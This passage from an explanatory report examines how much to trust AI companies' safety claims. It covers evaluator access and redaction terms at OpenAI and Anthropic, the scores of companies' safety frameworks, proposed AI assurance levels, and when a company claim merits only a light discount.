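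NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. On the published terms, the critics are right that the programme falls far short of the promise, though it still gives assessors far more access than an ordinary customer has.

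Anthropic's latest terms for METR come closer to what Altman described. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the bonnet with employee-level access") (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up its right to block their reports. It had that right over an earlier and much lighter review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but did not use it.

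| Evaluator and company | What the company may withhold | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues (METR) at Anthropic, October 2026 | The whole review or any part of it | The terms, and that Anthropic removed nothing |
| METR at Anthropic, acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether important findings depend on what Anthropic removed |
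| METR at Anthropic, terms announced in October 2026 | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Whether it thinks each redaction justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How the redactions limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on unreleased models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

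A veto does the most damage, because readers never learn about the reports that a company stopped. The reports they see may be the best of several, as with the three tests in the example above. Redaction does less harm if the evaluator can describe what is missing. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. It may, however, say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

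OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publishing their findings, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems first. The delay protects users if a finding would help an attacker, but it also lets a company announce a fix before the public has heard of the fault, so it helps to check the date of the test as well as the date of the report.

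GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every three months, and as much access as the company's own staff have for similar work. A six-week pilot falls well short of this, though Transluce and OpenAI intend a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### Written commitments and levels of assurance

It should be easier to hold a company to its safety framework, its policy for managing catastrophic risks, than to what its leaders say in interviews. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

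Many of the commitments fail the first step of the procedure because nobody could show that a company had broken them. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important actions such as a pause in development, or would take them "as appropriate". All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Independent oversight was mostly missing, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

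The low scores partly reflect a young field and a demanding standard. But a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so better commitments were possible. The law may also make existing commitments more expensive to break. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

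Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an outside audit can support. Level 1 corresponds to the best practice in use as of January 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for all developers of advanced AI. At level 2, which they set as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and consider the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

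METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic probably falls between the first two levels, since the team had deep access but studied only one question. By this scale, even the best outside work now available depends partly on the company's honesty about what it shows the assessors. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Without this condition, a company can keep citing a good result after replacing the system that was tested.

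### The case against heavy discounting

A reader who dismisses every company claim will miss real improvements. A retest found that Microsoft had cut its face-analysis errors for darker-skinned women 14-fold. A reader who had discounted Microsoft's 2018 claim as heavily as IBM's deserved would have expected a four-fold cut. The Cochrane review of medical trials also found a modest sponsorship effect, which justifies treating sponsored trials with caution but not ignoring them.

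Outside tests often come late, as the Columbia study of psychotic messages did, so a company's figure may be the only evidence about the system people are currently using. Companies can also measure things outsiders can't, such as how often a fault occurs across all real conversations.

If readers give a careful statement no more credit than a boast, a company gains no credibility with them by publishing its method or admitting what it has not fixed. It is better to give more credit to statements that do these things and discount the others more heavily.

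Outsiders should discount a claim only slightly when it is modest and specific, the company has published enough for others to repeat the test, and outsiders could quickly expose a failure. X's promise in January 2026 about the pictures on Grok's public account came close to meeting these conditions. The discount should also be small if the company has little to gain from the claim, or has made similar claims that held up when retested. Outsiders should heavily discount a broad claim about private conversations made by someone who is about to use it to justify a product decision.

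How sure a reader needs to be that a claim is true depends on what happens if it is wrong. If the claim has a 44% chance of being true, acting on it makes sense only if the gain from a real fix is at least 1.3 times the loss from a false one. At 87%, acting on it makes sense even if the loss would be nearly seven times the gain. A writer who checks every draft anyway can try a model on the company's word, but a hospital that plans to put the model's output into patients' records should wait for the test.
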